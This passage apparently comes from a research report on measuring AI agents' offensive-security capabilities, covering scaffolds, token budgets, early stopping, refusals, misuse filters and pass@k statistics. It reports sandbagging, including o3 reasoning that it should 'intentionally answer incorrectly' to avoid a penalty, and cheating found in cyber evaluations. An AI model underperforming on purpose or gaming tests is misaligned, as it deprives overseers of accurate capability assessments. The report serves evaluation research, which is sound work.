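In another version of the experiment, the model could look up parts of a code map with a tool. GPT-5.5 used the tool in every batch of files where it was available, while Gemma used it in only 3 of 32 batches in each run. Gemma found an average of 17.0 flaws with the tool available and 23.0 when a similar map was part of the prompt. A tester who simply offered a weak model more tools could therefore miss much of the benefit.

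### When newer models need less help

Simple agents had already done well on easier tests. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024), the nonprofit Palisade Research reported solving 95% of InterCode-CTF, a set of high-school-level capture-the-flag tasks, compared with 29% and 72% in earlier studies. Its agent used basic tools, a prompt that made the model plan, and several attempts per task. However, some of the success on this benchmark may reflect memorization. Shi and colleagues cite a later analysis in which about 14% of one frontier model's solutions appeared to have leaked, probably through its training data.

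Tests of the Incalmo toolkit provide a clearer example of a model needing less help than its predecessor. Incalmo turns a decision such as "scan this network" or "move to that machine" into the commands that carry it out. In 2025, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic tested six models on ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines. Without the toolkit, no model completed an attack, and only Claude Sonnet 3.5 extracted any files. With it, models fully compromised five of the networks and partly compromised four others. The researchers had built some of Incalmo's tools specifically for these scenarios.

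Anthropic later compared two of its models on one of these networks, a simulation of the 2017 data breach at the credit-reporting company Equifax. With a command line and standard security tools, Sonnet 3.5 searched its own machine, concluded it was in a restricted environment and stopped without scanning the target network. With the Incalmo toolkit, it completed the attack, but Incalmo handled the exploit.

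Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized the known flaw and wrote a working exploit using only the command line and standard tools. It succeeded in 2 of 5 attempts. But the newer model still could not make meaningful progress without the Incalmo toolkit on 5 of the 9 networks in Anthropic's tests.

Happe and Cito have seen a similar shift in their field from complex scaffolds to simpler ones as models improve. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 each took over all of Cochise's test network in three of five runs. Happe and Cito ask whether specialised security scaffolds are only a temporary substitute for better models. They still see uses for these scaffolds, such as supporting small models and enforcing safety limits.

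In early 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 found high-severity flaws in software without custom scaffolding, task-specific tools or specialised prompts. According to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026), the model found more than 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source libraries. It still had access to Python, debuggers and fuzzers, so it could run code and learn from the results. This is strong evidence that a capable model no longer needs a purpose-built scaffold to find real flaws. But it does not show how well the model would do without tools, or how many more flaws it would have found with a better scaffold.

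### Missing ability or an obstacle?

A scaffold supplies missing ability when it does part of the task that the model cannot do with ordinary tools. Incalmo did this for Sonnet 3.5 by handling the exploit. The successful attack therefore showed what the model and toolkit could do together, and only on networks that suited the toolkit. When Lin and colleagues ran Incalmo with GPT-5 on the university network, Incalmo's rigid task structure left GPT-5 stuck at the scanning stage, and it found nothing.

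In other cases, a better scaffold only removes an obstacle. Qwen3.7-Max scored zero on SWE-Test in Terminus 2 but passed 30.0% of the tasks in another general-purpose coding agent, so it must already have had the ability to pass some of them. GLM-5.1's improvement with the detailed prompt is probably another such case, since the prompt contained general advice and no description of the program's code. A score from the worse condition would have understated what a competent user could get from either model.

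Feedback is an intermediate case. The agent has to work out the correction itself, but it may be unable to tell what to correct unless the scaffold lets it run the program. Success with feedback counts as the model's skill if a real user could get the same information. A real user could see an error message, for example, but not a comparison with a hidden solution.

Better models can make a specialised toolkit unnecessary, but an unsuitable scaffold can still lower their scores. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites general, non-security agent tests in which switching from one scaffold to another lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 68% to 34% and GPT-5's from 46% to 12%.

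## How much does a larger computing budget reveal?

Even in a good scaffold, an agent fails if it runs out of tokens before it finishes the task. The token budget matters more for recent models, which can keep making progress through much longer attempts than earlier models could. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the cap on CTF tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated length of task that the leading models could complete reliably from about 2 hours of human work to about 14.

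### Why long tasks need many tokens

A model retains no text between turns, so the scaffold sends it the whole transcript again at every turn, including its earlier commands and their output. A token budget usually counts this repeated text each time. Suppose each turn adds 2,000 tokens. By the 50th turn, the input is about 100,000 tokens long, and the attempt has used about 2.5 million in total. Doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples the total, so 100 turns would use about 10 million.

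AISI compared token use with the time a skilled person would need. The comparison covered 78 of its own CTF tasks and 211 software-engineering tasks from METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. For each task, AISI took the successful run that used the fewest tokens, so the results don't simply reflect agents wasting effort. The relationship was roughly

*T* = *a* × *h*^*b*,

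where *T* is the number of tokens, *h* is the human time, *a* is a constant and *b* is between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person twice as long therefore needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. AISI also offers a rule of thumb: thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. Those figures grow much faster than the formula, which would give an hour-long task at most 60 times the tokens of a one-minute task, so they are only a loose guide.

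If every task has the same token cap, the model can make a full attempt at the short tasks but runs out of tokens on the long ones. The score then understates how long a task the model can complete, because the failures are concentrated among the longest tasks.

Individual tasks can differ greatly from this pattern. AISI's CTF suite has six tasks that take a human expert 8 hours or more, and AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens. Human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty for an AI system, so a very capable model may need few tokens for work that takes a person all day.

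### How compaction extends an attempt

A larger budget is useful only if the agent can continue after filling the model's context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. In the example above, an agent with a window of 200,000 tokens would fill it after 100 turns, having used about 10 million tokens in total. Unless it could continue past that point, any remaining budget would go unused.

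Context compaction solves this problem by having the model summarize its earlier turns. McFadyen and colleagues triggered compaction at 130,000 tokens, about 65% of the smallest context window among their models. If each turn still adds 2,000 tokens and the summaries are short, a budget of 50 million tokens would last about 750 turns.

A summary can leave out something the agent needs later, such as a password or the reason an earlier approach failed. *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, published by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' security skills, describes keeping track of such information as a weakness of late-2025 models. They often wrote correct commands but struggled to keep an accurate picture of the target and to change course when a strategy failed. A model with this weakness may gain little from a larger budget even when the scaffold supports long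 attempts.

### The AISI and Irregular study

In March 2026, AISI and Irregular published results from their private security tasks for models released through November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and used compaction, while Irregular allowed 1,000 turns and used a similar method. Testers had previously seen little benefit from larger budgets because many models soon stopped making progress. The newer models in this study benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size, while older models gained less.

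In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If *S*(*B*) is the success rate with budget *B*, then

*S*(*B*) ≈ *S*(*B*₀) + *g* × log₂(*B*/*B*₀),

where *B*₀ is a starting budget and *g* is the gain from one doubling. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That is a gain of 25 points over 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points each. To gain another 5.4 points, the tester would have to allow 100 million tokens. The formula can hold only over a limited range, since a success rate cannot pass 100%.

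*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reports a similar pattern on four agent benchmarks. Solutions kept improving between 100,000 and 100 million tokens, but the gain from each tenfold increase eventually stopped growing and then tended to shrink.

About 8% of AISI's tasks needed between 10 million and 50 million tokens to solve. In a suite of 71 tasks, that would be about six that seemed impossible for the models at 10 million. The average doesn't show how unevenly the gain is spread across tasks, since extra tokens do nothing for a task the agent has already solved.

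An attempt with the full budget available was fairly cheap. AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular's average cost per attempt ranged from under $1 for easy tasks to $20 for most hard ones, and approached $100 for a few. Most of the expense comes from repeating attempts. At $10 per attempt, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 for one model. Irregular proposed tracking cost per success at different budgets to see when longer attempts stop being worth the money.

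AISI considered its samples large enough to show that success rises with budget but too small to estimate success rates precisely. It also could not separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's, although the newer models gained more than the older ones in the same type of scaffold. Because the tasks are private, models are less likely to have seen the answers in training, but outside researchers cannot rerun the tests.

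Other evidence suggests that the models themselves had changed. On the hardest of Irregular's private tasks, success rose from near zero in mid-2025 to roughly 60% by late autumn. Irregular attributes this to better reasoning, training data and scaffolds, so the result does not isolate the effect of the models either.

### Does extra budget help with every kind of task?

In June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues compared the effect of budget on seven benchmarks. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on the five benchmarks outside security, using the same scaffold for all of them. Each model made five attempts per task with feedback on whether its answers were correct and five without. A model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but the software stopped the attempt if the model kept repeating the same answer.

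For the other two benchmarks, AISI's set of 71 CTF tasks and its cyber range The Last Ones, the researchers used data that AISI had already collected. Ten models, from OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) to Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), had made five attempts at each CTF task, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt.

McFadyen and colleagues recorded how many tokens each attempt had used when it first reached its best score. For a benchmark with yes-or-no results, the score at budget *t* is the share of attempts that succeeded within *t* tokens. A single set of long attempts therefore produces a capability curve, the model's score at each budget, without separate tests at every budget. The method assumes that the agent would have worked the same way under a smaller cap.

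*Beyond Success Rate* used a similar method with spending limits and found that extra budget on Cybench helped some models much more than others. DeepSeek v4 Pro appeared to gain almost nothing, but its original runs had a low cap, so they provided little information about larger budgets.

The table gives the average gains on the five benchmarks outside security. The starting budget is the usual one in published tests, or the top of the usual range.

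| Benchmark | Type of task | Increase in token budget | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level questions | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 |

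The two software benchmarks gained little partly because their usual budgets were already large. When AISI instead compared budgets of 1 million and 10 million tokens, results on these benchmarks improved by about 25%. A claim that extra budget "adds little" therefore needs to state the starting budget.

On HealthBench, by contrast, a more than 600-fold increase in the budget produced a gain of 0.3 points, and all six models levelled off within the original 16,000 tokens. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit. A model answering a medical question has no equivalent test, and in this experiment it had no tools either. But McFadyen and colleagues caution that the scaffold or the automatic grading could also have limited the gains.

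On the CTF tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. However, a model would have needed only two successes in the second half of the budget, out of 355 attempts, to count as "still improving".

The agents in the CTF tests were told whether they had succeeded, and AISI did not collect comparable attempts without that feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, allowing more submissions added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without it. The difference is probably smaller for CTF tasks, because an agent that has found a flag can usually recognize it. It could be larger in a search for unknown flaws, which have no flag to recognize.

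Some CTF scores may also be too high. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A longer attempt may give an agent more chances to find a shortcut as well as a real solution.

### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model can score higher because it solves tasks that older models could not, because it succeeds more consistently, or because it finishes before the tokens run out. McFadyen and colleagues measured these three kinds of progress separately. They defined reach as the share of tasks that a model solved in at least two of its attempts, so a single lucky success does not count. Reliability is the share of attempts at those tasks that succeeded, and efficiency is the number of output tokens the model needed to solve them.

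According to the researchers' statistical fit, the newest model was about 49 percentage points more likely than the oldest to be able to solve a CTF task of average difficulty. On tasks that a model could solve at all, the success rate rose by about 22 points over the same year, and output tokens per solution fell by about three quarters. The likelihood of being able to solve a task and the success rate on solvable tasks both rose more for harder tasks.

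Progress was less even on the other benchmarks. Newer models were not significantly more efficient on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam, and AISI found that they did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of individual tasks, depending on the suite.

A fixed token cap can distort comparisons between models. Suppose an older model needs 8 million tokens to solve a task and a newer one needs 2 million. With a cap of 2.5 million, only the newer model succeeds, so an improvement in efficiency looks like a new ability. Now suppose the newer model can also solve a harder task, which no older model could solve at any budget, but needs 20 million tokens to do it. Both models fail the harder task under the same cap, so the score doesn't reflect the new ability.

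Across the CTF tests, newer models' scores also rose more steeply as the budget increased, so the gap between an old and a new model was larger at 50 million tokens than at a small budget. A test with a low token cap understates newer models' skill more than older models', so it also understates how fast models are improving.

### How budget changes the measured rate of progress

Researchers often describe that rate with time horizons. A model's 80% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long humans take, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. To estimate it, testers fit a curve to the model's success rates on tasks of different lengths. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.

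With the cap at 2.5 million, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of 8 months. METR's results for software tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months, close to AISI's February estimate. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than AISI's trend predicted, even under the low cap.

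AISI later repeated the calculation with a budget of 50 million tokens. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper than with 2.5 million. An increase of that size would, for example, shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9 months. (AISI did not publish the 2.9-month figure, and the 4.7-month estimate covers a longer period.) With the larger budget, one recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours, and the estimate for the current frontier rose from about 2 hours to 14.

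The 14-hour figure is much less certain than the finding that larger budgets lengthen the horizon. The longest task in AISI's suite takes a human 12 hours, so the estimate is longer than any task AISI tested. It also depends heavily on the six tasks of 8 hours or more, for which AISI has few human timings. In May 2026, AISI said that success rates without the 2.5-million cap were too high for it to calculate a time horizon. The July estimate used a fitting method that normally keeps results within bounds when a model solves nearly every task, so the exact number of hours may depend partly on the method.

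Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, found a similar effect on a different set of 291 tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million. Using the smaller budget, Lyptus estimated that horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and thought progress was probably faster. Its hours are not directly comparable with AISI's, because it measures horizons at a 50% success rate, which produces longer times than AISI's 80%. If Lyptus gave the model a second try only at the tasks it had failed, some of the increase in horizon would come from the extra try rather than the larger budget.

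The proportional gains are easier to compare. Lyptus's figures imply that doubling the budget multiplied the horizon by about 1.7, and AISI's imply about 1.5 or 1.6. If agents failed longer tasks only because they ran out of tokens, doubling the budget would multiply the horizon by 2 to 2.7, according to AISI's formula for token use. Some of these failures therefore probably have other causes, such as a missing skill or a mistake the agent never recovers from.

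### The Last Ones

AISI tested models with even larger budgets on its cyber range The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It found that no model could complete the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. A test that stopped at 10 million would have recorded a success rate of zero for every model, including those that could finish with a larger budget.

In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. It finished an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the token limit, so AISI expected a larger budget to raise its score. A later version of the model completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts with the same limit.

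McFadyen and colleagues found that this later version of Mythos Preview stopped making further progress, on average, within 100 million tokens. Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five models they compared, did too. Sonnet 4.5 had probably reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps and had less room to improve. The other three models were still improving.

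These results come from very few attempts. McFadyen and colleagues ran five per model. In AISI's April comparison, three older models made 15 attempts with up to 10 million tokens but only five with up to 100 million, so their average progress beyond 10 million is less certain. Like other range results, these are also weak evidence about finding unknown flaws in code.

More tokens don't make weaker models perform as well as stronger ones. In July 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) published the results of a joint test with AISI, which used a simulated network attack. The leading American models reached step 28.5 on average, while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached step 17. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3 had up to 100 million tokens per attempt and completed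 the attack once in 10 attempts.

The Last Ones has no active defenders, and AISI did not penalize agents for actions that would set off security alerts. An agent could therefore use tens of millions of tokens trying different approaches without risk of discovery. On a monitored network, such a long search would give defenders more chances to notice and stop the attack.

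## Which test failures are not failures of ability?

An agent with suitable tools and a large token budget can still score zero because it stops early, refuses the task, runs into a broken test environment or underperforms on purpose. A pass-or-fail score doesn't distinguish these causes from a lack of skill, so testers need other evidence.

### Agents that stop early

Kang, Gwon and Park (*Stopping Is Not the Limit*, 2026) measured how much early stopping lowers scores on ExploitBench. In the benchmark's 41 tasks, models try to exploit known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine and do not search for new ones. The researchers gave two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, up to 2,000 turns per attempt instead of the usual 300.

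In the ordinary set-up, an attempt ends as soon as the model replies without calling a tool, for instance to say that it has finished or is stuck. DeepSeek and MiMo each made 123 attempts, and 119 of DeepSeek's (96.7%) and 114 of MiMo's (92.7%) ended this way with turns left. The benchmark's prompt, which Lee and Brumley published, already includes an instruction not to give up.

In a second setup, the scaffold answered each of these replies with a fixed message asking the model to keep working. It also had the model summarize its work when the running text reached 850,000 tokens. The average number of verified achievements per attempt, out of ExploitBench's 16, rose from 3.07 to 4.90 for DeepSeek and from 3.02 to 5.39 for MiMo. MiMo's averages are less certain because they come from one attempt per task instead of three.

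The second set-up added both the message and the summaries, but the summaries alone would have changed little, since only one of the 246 ordinary attempts ended because the context window was full. Kang and colleagues also checked what happened in each continued attempt after the model first tried to stop. The model went on to a new achievement in about half of these attempts (53 of 116 for DeepSeek and 22 of 41 for MiMo).

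The gains soon faded. DeepSeek averaged 1.57 new achievements between turns 101 and 200, but only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600. By then, about 42% of its replies were further attempts to stop, which used up turns without running anything.

### Untested judgments that a goal is impossible

The summaries sometimes made matters worse. In 83% of DeepSeek's continued attempts and 49% of MiMo's, at least one summary contained a claim that a remaining goal was impossible, and the model then started again with that claim in its context. DeepSeek tried to stop after an average of 66 turns when the summary contained such a claim and 116 turns when it didn't.

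The models sometimes wrongly judged a goal impossible. Kang and colleagues counted 43 cases in which DeepSeek later reached such a goal, and 18 for MiMo. Overall, though, the models reached goals about half as often after judging them impossible as in attempts with no such judgment (10.6% against 21.8% for DeepSeek). This comparison exaggerates the harm from these judgments, because the researchers counted only successes that came after a judgment but counted successes at any time in the other attempts. Hard tasks may also cause both the judgments and the failures.

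The researchers built a context method called SCoRe to test whether better summaries would help. When at least four of the model's last 20 replies are attempts to stop, the scaffold has the model write a summary and start again from it. The summary must list any judgment that something is impossible under a separate heading for unproven conclusions, and word it as something the model has not yet found a way to do.

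The table gives average achievements on the 21 of the 41 tasks where Claude Mythos Preview had run its own code, either in the standard set-up or, as Cheng and colleagues explain, in a variant with extra prompts.

| Set-up | DeepSeek | MiMo |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt ends when the model stops | 3.51 | 4.10 |
| Model asked to continue, with ordinary summaries | 5.95 | 6.38 |
| Relabelling only | 5.32 | – |
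| Early restarts only | 6.14 | – |
| SCoRe (both) | 6.65 | 7.62 |

Relabelling helped only when combined with early restarts. On its own, it scored below ordinary summaries. Differences of half a point may be due to chance, since each average covers 21 very uneven tasks with three attempts at each. SCoRe's advantage also disappeared when the scaffold summarized at 250,000 tokens instead of 850,000 (SCoRe scored 5.49 and ordinary summaries scored 5.68).

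The gap between ordinary stopping and SCoRe is much larger. In the ordinary set-up, neither model ran its own code on any of the 21 tasks. With SCoRe, DeepSeek did so on 2 and MiMo on 5. MiMo also covered more of the 16 achievements than GPT-5.5 had in 300 turns. A tester who ended each run when the model first stopped would have concluded that neither model could complete these exploits.

### Early stopping in ExploitGym and ExploitBench

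*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) reports early stopping on a larger set of 898 known flaws in ordinary programs, the V8 engine and the Linux kernel. The agent receives an input that triggers the flaw and has two hours to turn it into a working exploit. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 7 tasks, while its predecessor, Opus 4.6, succeeded on 15. Opus 4.7 spent an average of 14 minutes on each task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6, and according to the logs, it often decided early that the flaw was not exploitable. Gemini 3.1 Pro did the same.

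Such a decision may be correct, because nobody has a working exploit for every flaw in the benchmark. But the agents together exploited 239 of them, so 232 of those that Opus 4.7 failed on were certainly exploitable. Wang and colleagues did not report asking it to continue, and they ran it at a lower reasoning-effort setting than Opus 4.6. The results therefore don't show how many more flaws it could have exploited.

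Lee and Brumley tried prompting models to continue in one version of ExploitBench. The scaffold sent a message when a model stopped early, when it had gone 50 turns without submitting anything for grading, and when it had used three quarters of its turns. The number of bugs on which GPT-5.5 gained some control of the engine's internal memory rose from 13 to 22. For Gemini 3.1 Pro it fell from 16 to 8, partly because connection failures ended about three times as many attempts. Mythos Preview ran its own code on 16 bugs with the messages and 18 without them. Because the experiment used all three messages at once, it can't isolate the effect of asking a model to continue.

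Lee and Brumley doubt that a larger budget would have taken the weaker models much further, because failed attempts did not cluster at the 300-turn limit. But a model that gives up too soon, as DeepSeek and MiMo did, would also leave turns unused. Early stopping is still unlikely to be the whole explanation, because none of the eight public models ran its own code on any bug when the scaffold sent these messages.

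### What AISI found in 6,390 transcripts

Testers can find many of these problems by reading the transcript of an attempt, which records the model's messages, its tool calls and the results. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* summarizes a study of 6,390 transcripts. They came from nine models, released between February 2024 and May 2025, that each attempted 71 CTF tasks ten times, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI anonymized the models as A1 to A4 and B1 to B5, with one letter for each developer.

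The researchers first read a sample of failed attempts to see what had gone wrong. They then counted messages and tool calls across all the transcripts, searched for phrases typical of refusals, and had another language model label the messages in a smaller sample. These checks caught faults that the scores had hidden:

- **Refusals:** B4 refused throughout about 30% of its attempts. It did so mostly by entering an apology in the tool for submitting flags, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts.
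- **Policy warnings:** 31% of B5's transcripts contained a usage-policy warning from the developer, and 10% contained a standard refusal.
- **Resignation:** On ten tasks that no model solved, B1, B2 and B3 often wrote that the task was unsolvable, asked for more information or told the user what to do next. Such statements appeared in 20–60% of their messages.
- **Unused tools:** B1, B2 and B3 called a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages, although the instructions required one every time. Errors in the format of tool calls were very rare.

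AISI did not publish the share of all failures that came from refusals or tool faults. For B4, refusals must account for more than 30% of failures, because every refused attempt failed and some of the others succeeded. AISI concluded that it could not tell whether B4 could solve the tasks it had refused.

Resignation is harder to interpret, because a model may stop using its tools either because it gave up too soon or because it ran out of ideas and would have failed anyway. A transcript can show that the model stopped, but testers have to repeat the attempt with a different prompt or scaffold to learn whether it could have succeeded. AISI did not do this, and it acknowledges that fixing the faults might not have raised the scores. The newest model from each developer, A4 and B5, showed almost no resignation.

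### Broken environments and scoring errors

Sometimes the fault lies in the test itself. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from general agent tests. Adding a missing tool often improved results by more than 10%, and a scoring bug in one of METR's suites caused a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In security tests, the problem may be a missing file or a tool that cuts its output short. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes joint tests by several countries' AI safety institutes in which reviewers looked for both problems.

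A scoring rule can also count a real success as a failure. In ExploitGym, an agent proves that it has broken in by retrieving a secret flag, but it gets credit only if it used the flaw it was given. GPT-5.5 retrieved 210 flags and received credit for 120. In the other 90 cases, it got in by another route, most often through a stronger flaw near the assigned one. The rule makes sense for testing whether an agent can exploit a particular flaw, but some of those 90 failures may be the benchmark's most relevant results on finding flaws. Others may have relied on flaws already known in old software.

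In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) used language models to look for tool failures and other faults, because checking every transcript by hand takes too long. The researchers confirmed faults in five widely used benchmarks, but the method missed some, and its accuracy varied between benchmarks.

They also calculated how many transcripts a tester must check before concluding that faults are rare. Suppose that 5% of transcripts contain a fault and that a human reviewer notices 80% of the faults. The chance of noticing none in 75 transcripts is

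(1 − 0.05 × 0.8)^75 ≈ 0.05.

A reviewer who finds no faults in 75 transcripts can be fairly confident that the true fault rate is below 5%. An automated check that detects only half of the faults would have to find none in about 120 transcripts to support the same conclusion.

### Refusals and misuse filters

Developers reduce misuse in two main ways, and both can lower a model's test score. Safety training teaches the model to decline requests that look harmful, and a security test can look much like an attack. Misuse filters are separate software that screens the model's inputs and outputs and blocks anything that resembles an attack. Either one may end the attempt before the model has shown any skill.

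Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym through an OpenAI programme that switches off the filters for approved security researchers. The model produced 120 successful exploits. When they turned the default filters back on, it produced none. The filters blocked the agent before its first tool call in 88.2% of cases, and in the rest it never got beyond examining the target.

Safety training can still cause a model to refuse tasks after the filters are switched off. GPT-5.4 refused 36 of the ExploitGym tasks and GLM-5.1 refused 23. Refusals also depend on the scaffold, as they did with Claude Code and ARTEMIS on the university network.

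Testers also differ in how they treat a refusal. In *Beyond Success Rate*, the scaffold ended a Cybench attempt at the first refusal it detected. The paper counts such attempts as failures and reports the refusal rate next to the score. AISI's testers asked DeepSeek V4-Pro again when it refused. The same model could score higher under AISI's approach.

A reader who knows the refusal rate can calculate how often the model succeeded when it tried. This rate is *S*/(1 − *r*), where *S* is the overall success rate and *r* is the share of attempts refused. For example, a model that succeeds in 28% of all attempts and refuses 30% has a success rate of 40% when it tries. It would not necessarily succeed in 40% of the refused attempts, because those tasks may be harder.

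A test with safeguards disabled estimates what the model could do for someone the safeguards do not stop, such as an approved researcher, someone who has stolen the model or an attacker who has bypassed the filters. A test with safeguards on estimates what an ordinary customer could get. Wang and colleagues used their standard prompts, so GPT-5.5's result of zero with filters on applies only to someone who does not try to evade them. A determined attacker might get more, so neither 120 nor zero reliably estimates what that attacker could do.

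### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. A developer could train a model to do it in order to avoid restrictions, or a model could do it without being told to. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) summarizes earlier research, which found that leading models could underperform selectively when instructed to, and that some did so in experiments without a direct instruction. Kirgis and colleagues quote the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3, which predicted a penalty for doing too well on physics questions and concluded that "we should intentionally answer incorrectly".

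*Propensities Please* (2026) describes one way to measure deliberate underperformance. The researchers told a model that its developers would modify it if it scored highly on tests of dangerous abilities, and instructed it to secretly do worse on them. They then gave it harmless tasks, either with no label or with a note presenting them as part of a dangerous-capability test. A lower score with the note would show that the model was holding back.

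That comparison works because the testers control the label. In an ordinary test, a model may recognize from the task itself that it is being tested. A low score could then mean that the model lacks the skill or is hiding it, and the transcript may not show which. But a model that recognizes a test isn't necessarily underperforming. In another case Kirgis and colleagues cite, o3 considered underperforming and then answered honestly.

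On multiple-choice questions, a score well below chance can suggest that a model is underperforming deliberately, because avoiding the right answers so consistently requires being able to identify them. But in *Below-Chance Blindness*, small models told to underperform tended to favor certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. The check also doesn't work for most vulnerability tests, because random guessing almost never produces a working exploit, so the chance score is close to zero and a model can't score noticeably below it.

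Testers can also check whether a model already has a skill by fine-tuning it, which means briefly training it further on correct solutions to similar tasks, and then testing it again. A few examples are unlikely to teach a model how to exploit complex software, so a large improvement suggests that it already had the skill. The evidence is weaker after longer training, which could teach the skill. Even a few examples might help a model that wasn't deliberately underperforming, by showing it the expected format.

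Testers need to know how often a check wrongly flags a model as deliberately underperforming. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested detection methods for this error. One team fine-tuned five models, training some to underperform on tests and others to behave oddly while performing normally, and a second team had to work out which were which.

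## What do repeated attempts measure?

An agent that works properly and makes a full effort can still fail by chance. A model usually generates text partly at random, so two attempts at the same task may take different routes and only one may succeed. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 software-repair tasks and found that attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text.

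By repeating each task, testers can report how often a single attempt succeeds (pass@1) or the share of tasks on which at least one of several attempts succeeds (pass@k). Pass@k can be several times pass@1, and pass@1 alone isn't enough to calculate it.

### Estimating pass@k

Let *p* be an agent's chance of success in one attempt at a particular task. If the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so for that task

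pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

The tester doesn't know *p*. The simplest method is to make exactly *k* attempts and record whether any succeeded, but this gives only a yes or no for each task and depends heavily on luck. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced what is now the standard estimator while testing Codex, an early OpenAI coding model. They made more than *k* attempts (200 per task, for values of *k* up to 100) and calculated how often a random selection of *k* of them would include a success.

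Suppose *n* attempts produced *c* successes. There are C(*n*, *k*) ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) of those choices contain only failures. The estimate is therefore

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

The tester calculates this for each task and averages the results. For *k* = 1, the formula reduces to *c*/*n*, the share of attempts that succeeded.

For example, suppose an agent succeeds in 3 of 30 attempts and the tester wants to estimate pass@10. A random selection of ten attempts misses every success only if all three successes are among the 20 attempts left out. The chance of that is (20/30) × (19/29) × (18/28), or about 0.28, so the pass@10 estimate is about 0.72.

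The standard estimator of pass@k is unbiased because any *k* of the *n* attempts are a fair sample of what *k* attempts would produce, and the formula averages over all such samples. A shortcut is to treat 3/30 as the true chance of success and calculate 1 − 0.9^10, which gives 0.65, but Chen and colleagues showed that this underestimates pass@k on average. The shortcut amounts to drawing ten attempts from the 30 and putting each one back before drawing the next, so the same failure can be drawn more than once.

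The shortcut underestimates pass@10 on average because bad luck lowers its result more than good luck raises it. If the agent had succeeded once in 30 attempts instead of three times, the shortcut would give 0.29, which is 0.36 lower. Five successes would give 0.84, only 0.19 higher. For an agent with a true 10% chance of success per attempt, the true pass@10 is 0.65. Over many repetitions of the 30-attempt test, the standard estimator would average 0.65 and the shortcut about 0.59.

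The standard estimator's errors tend to cancel out over many tasks, unlike the shortcut's, but it isn't closer to the truth every time. If the agent's true chance of success per attempt is exactly 10%, the shortcut's 0.65 is correct in this example and the standard estimator's 0.72 is too high.

### Having a success and recognizing it

pass@k counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeded, even if the agent could not tell which one. Chen and colleagues compare it to letting an oracle that knows the test answers choose the best of *k* attempts. Their strongest model solved 37.7% of programming problems with one attempt. With 100 attempts, it produced at least one correct program for 77.5% of them. But when the researchers submitted only the program to which the model had assigned the highest average probability, the score was 44.5%.

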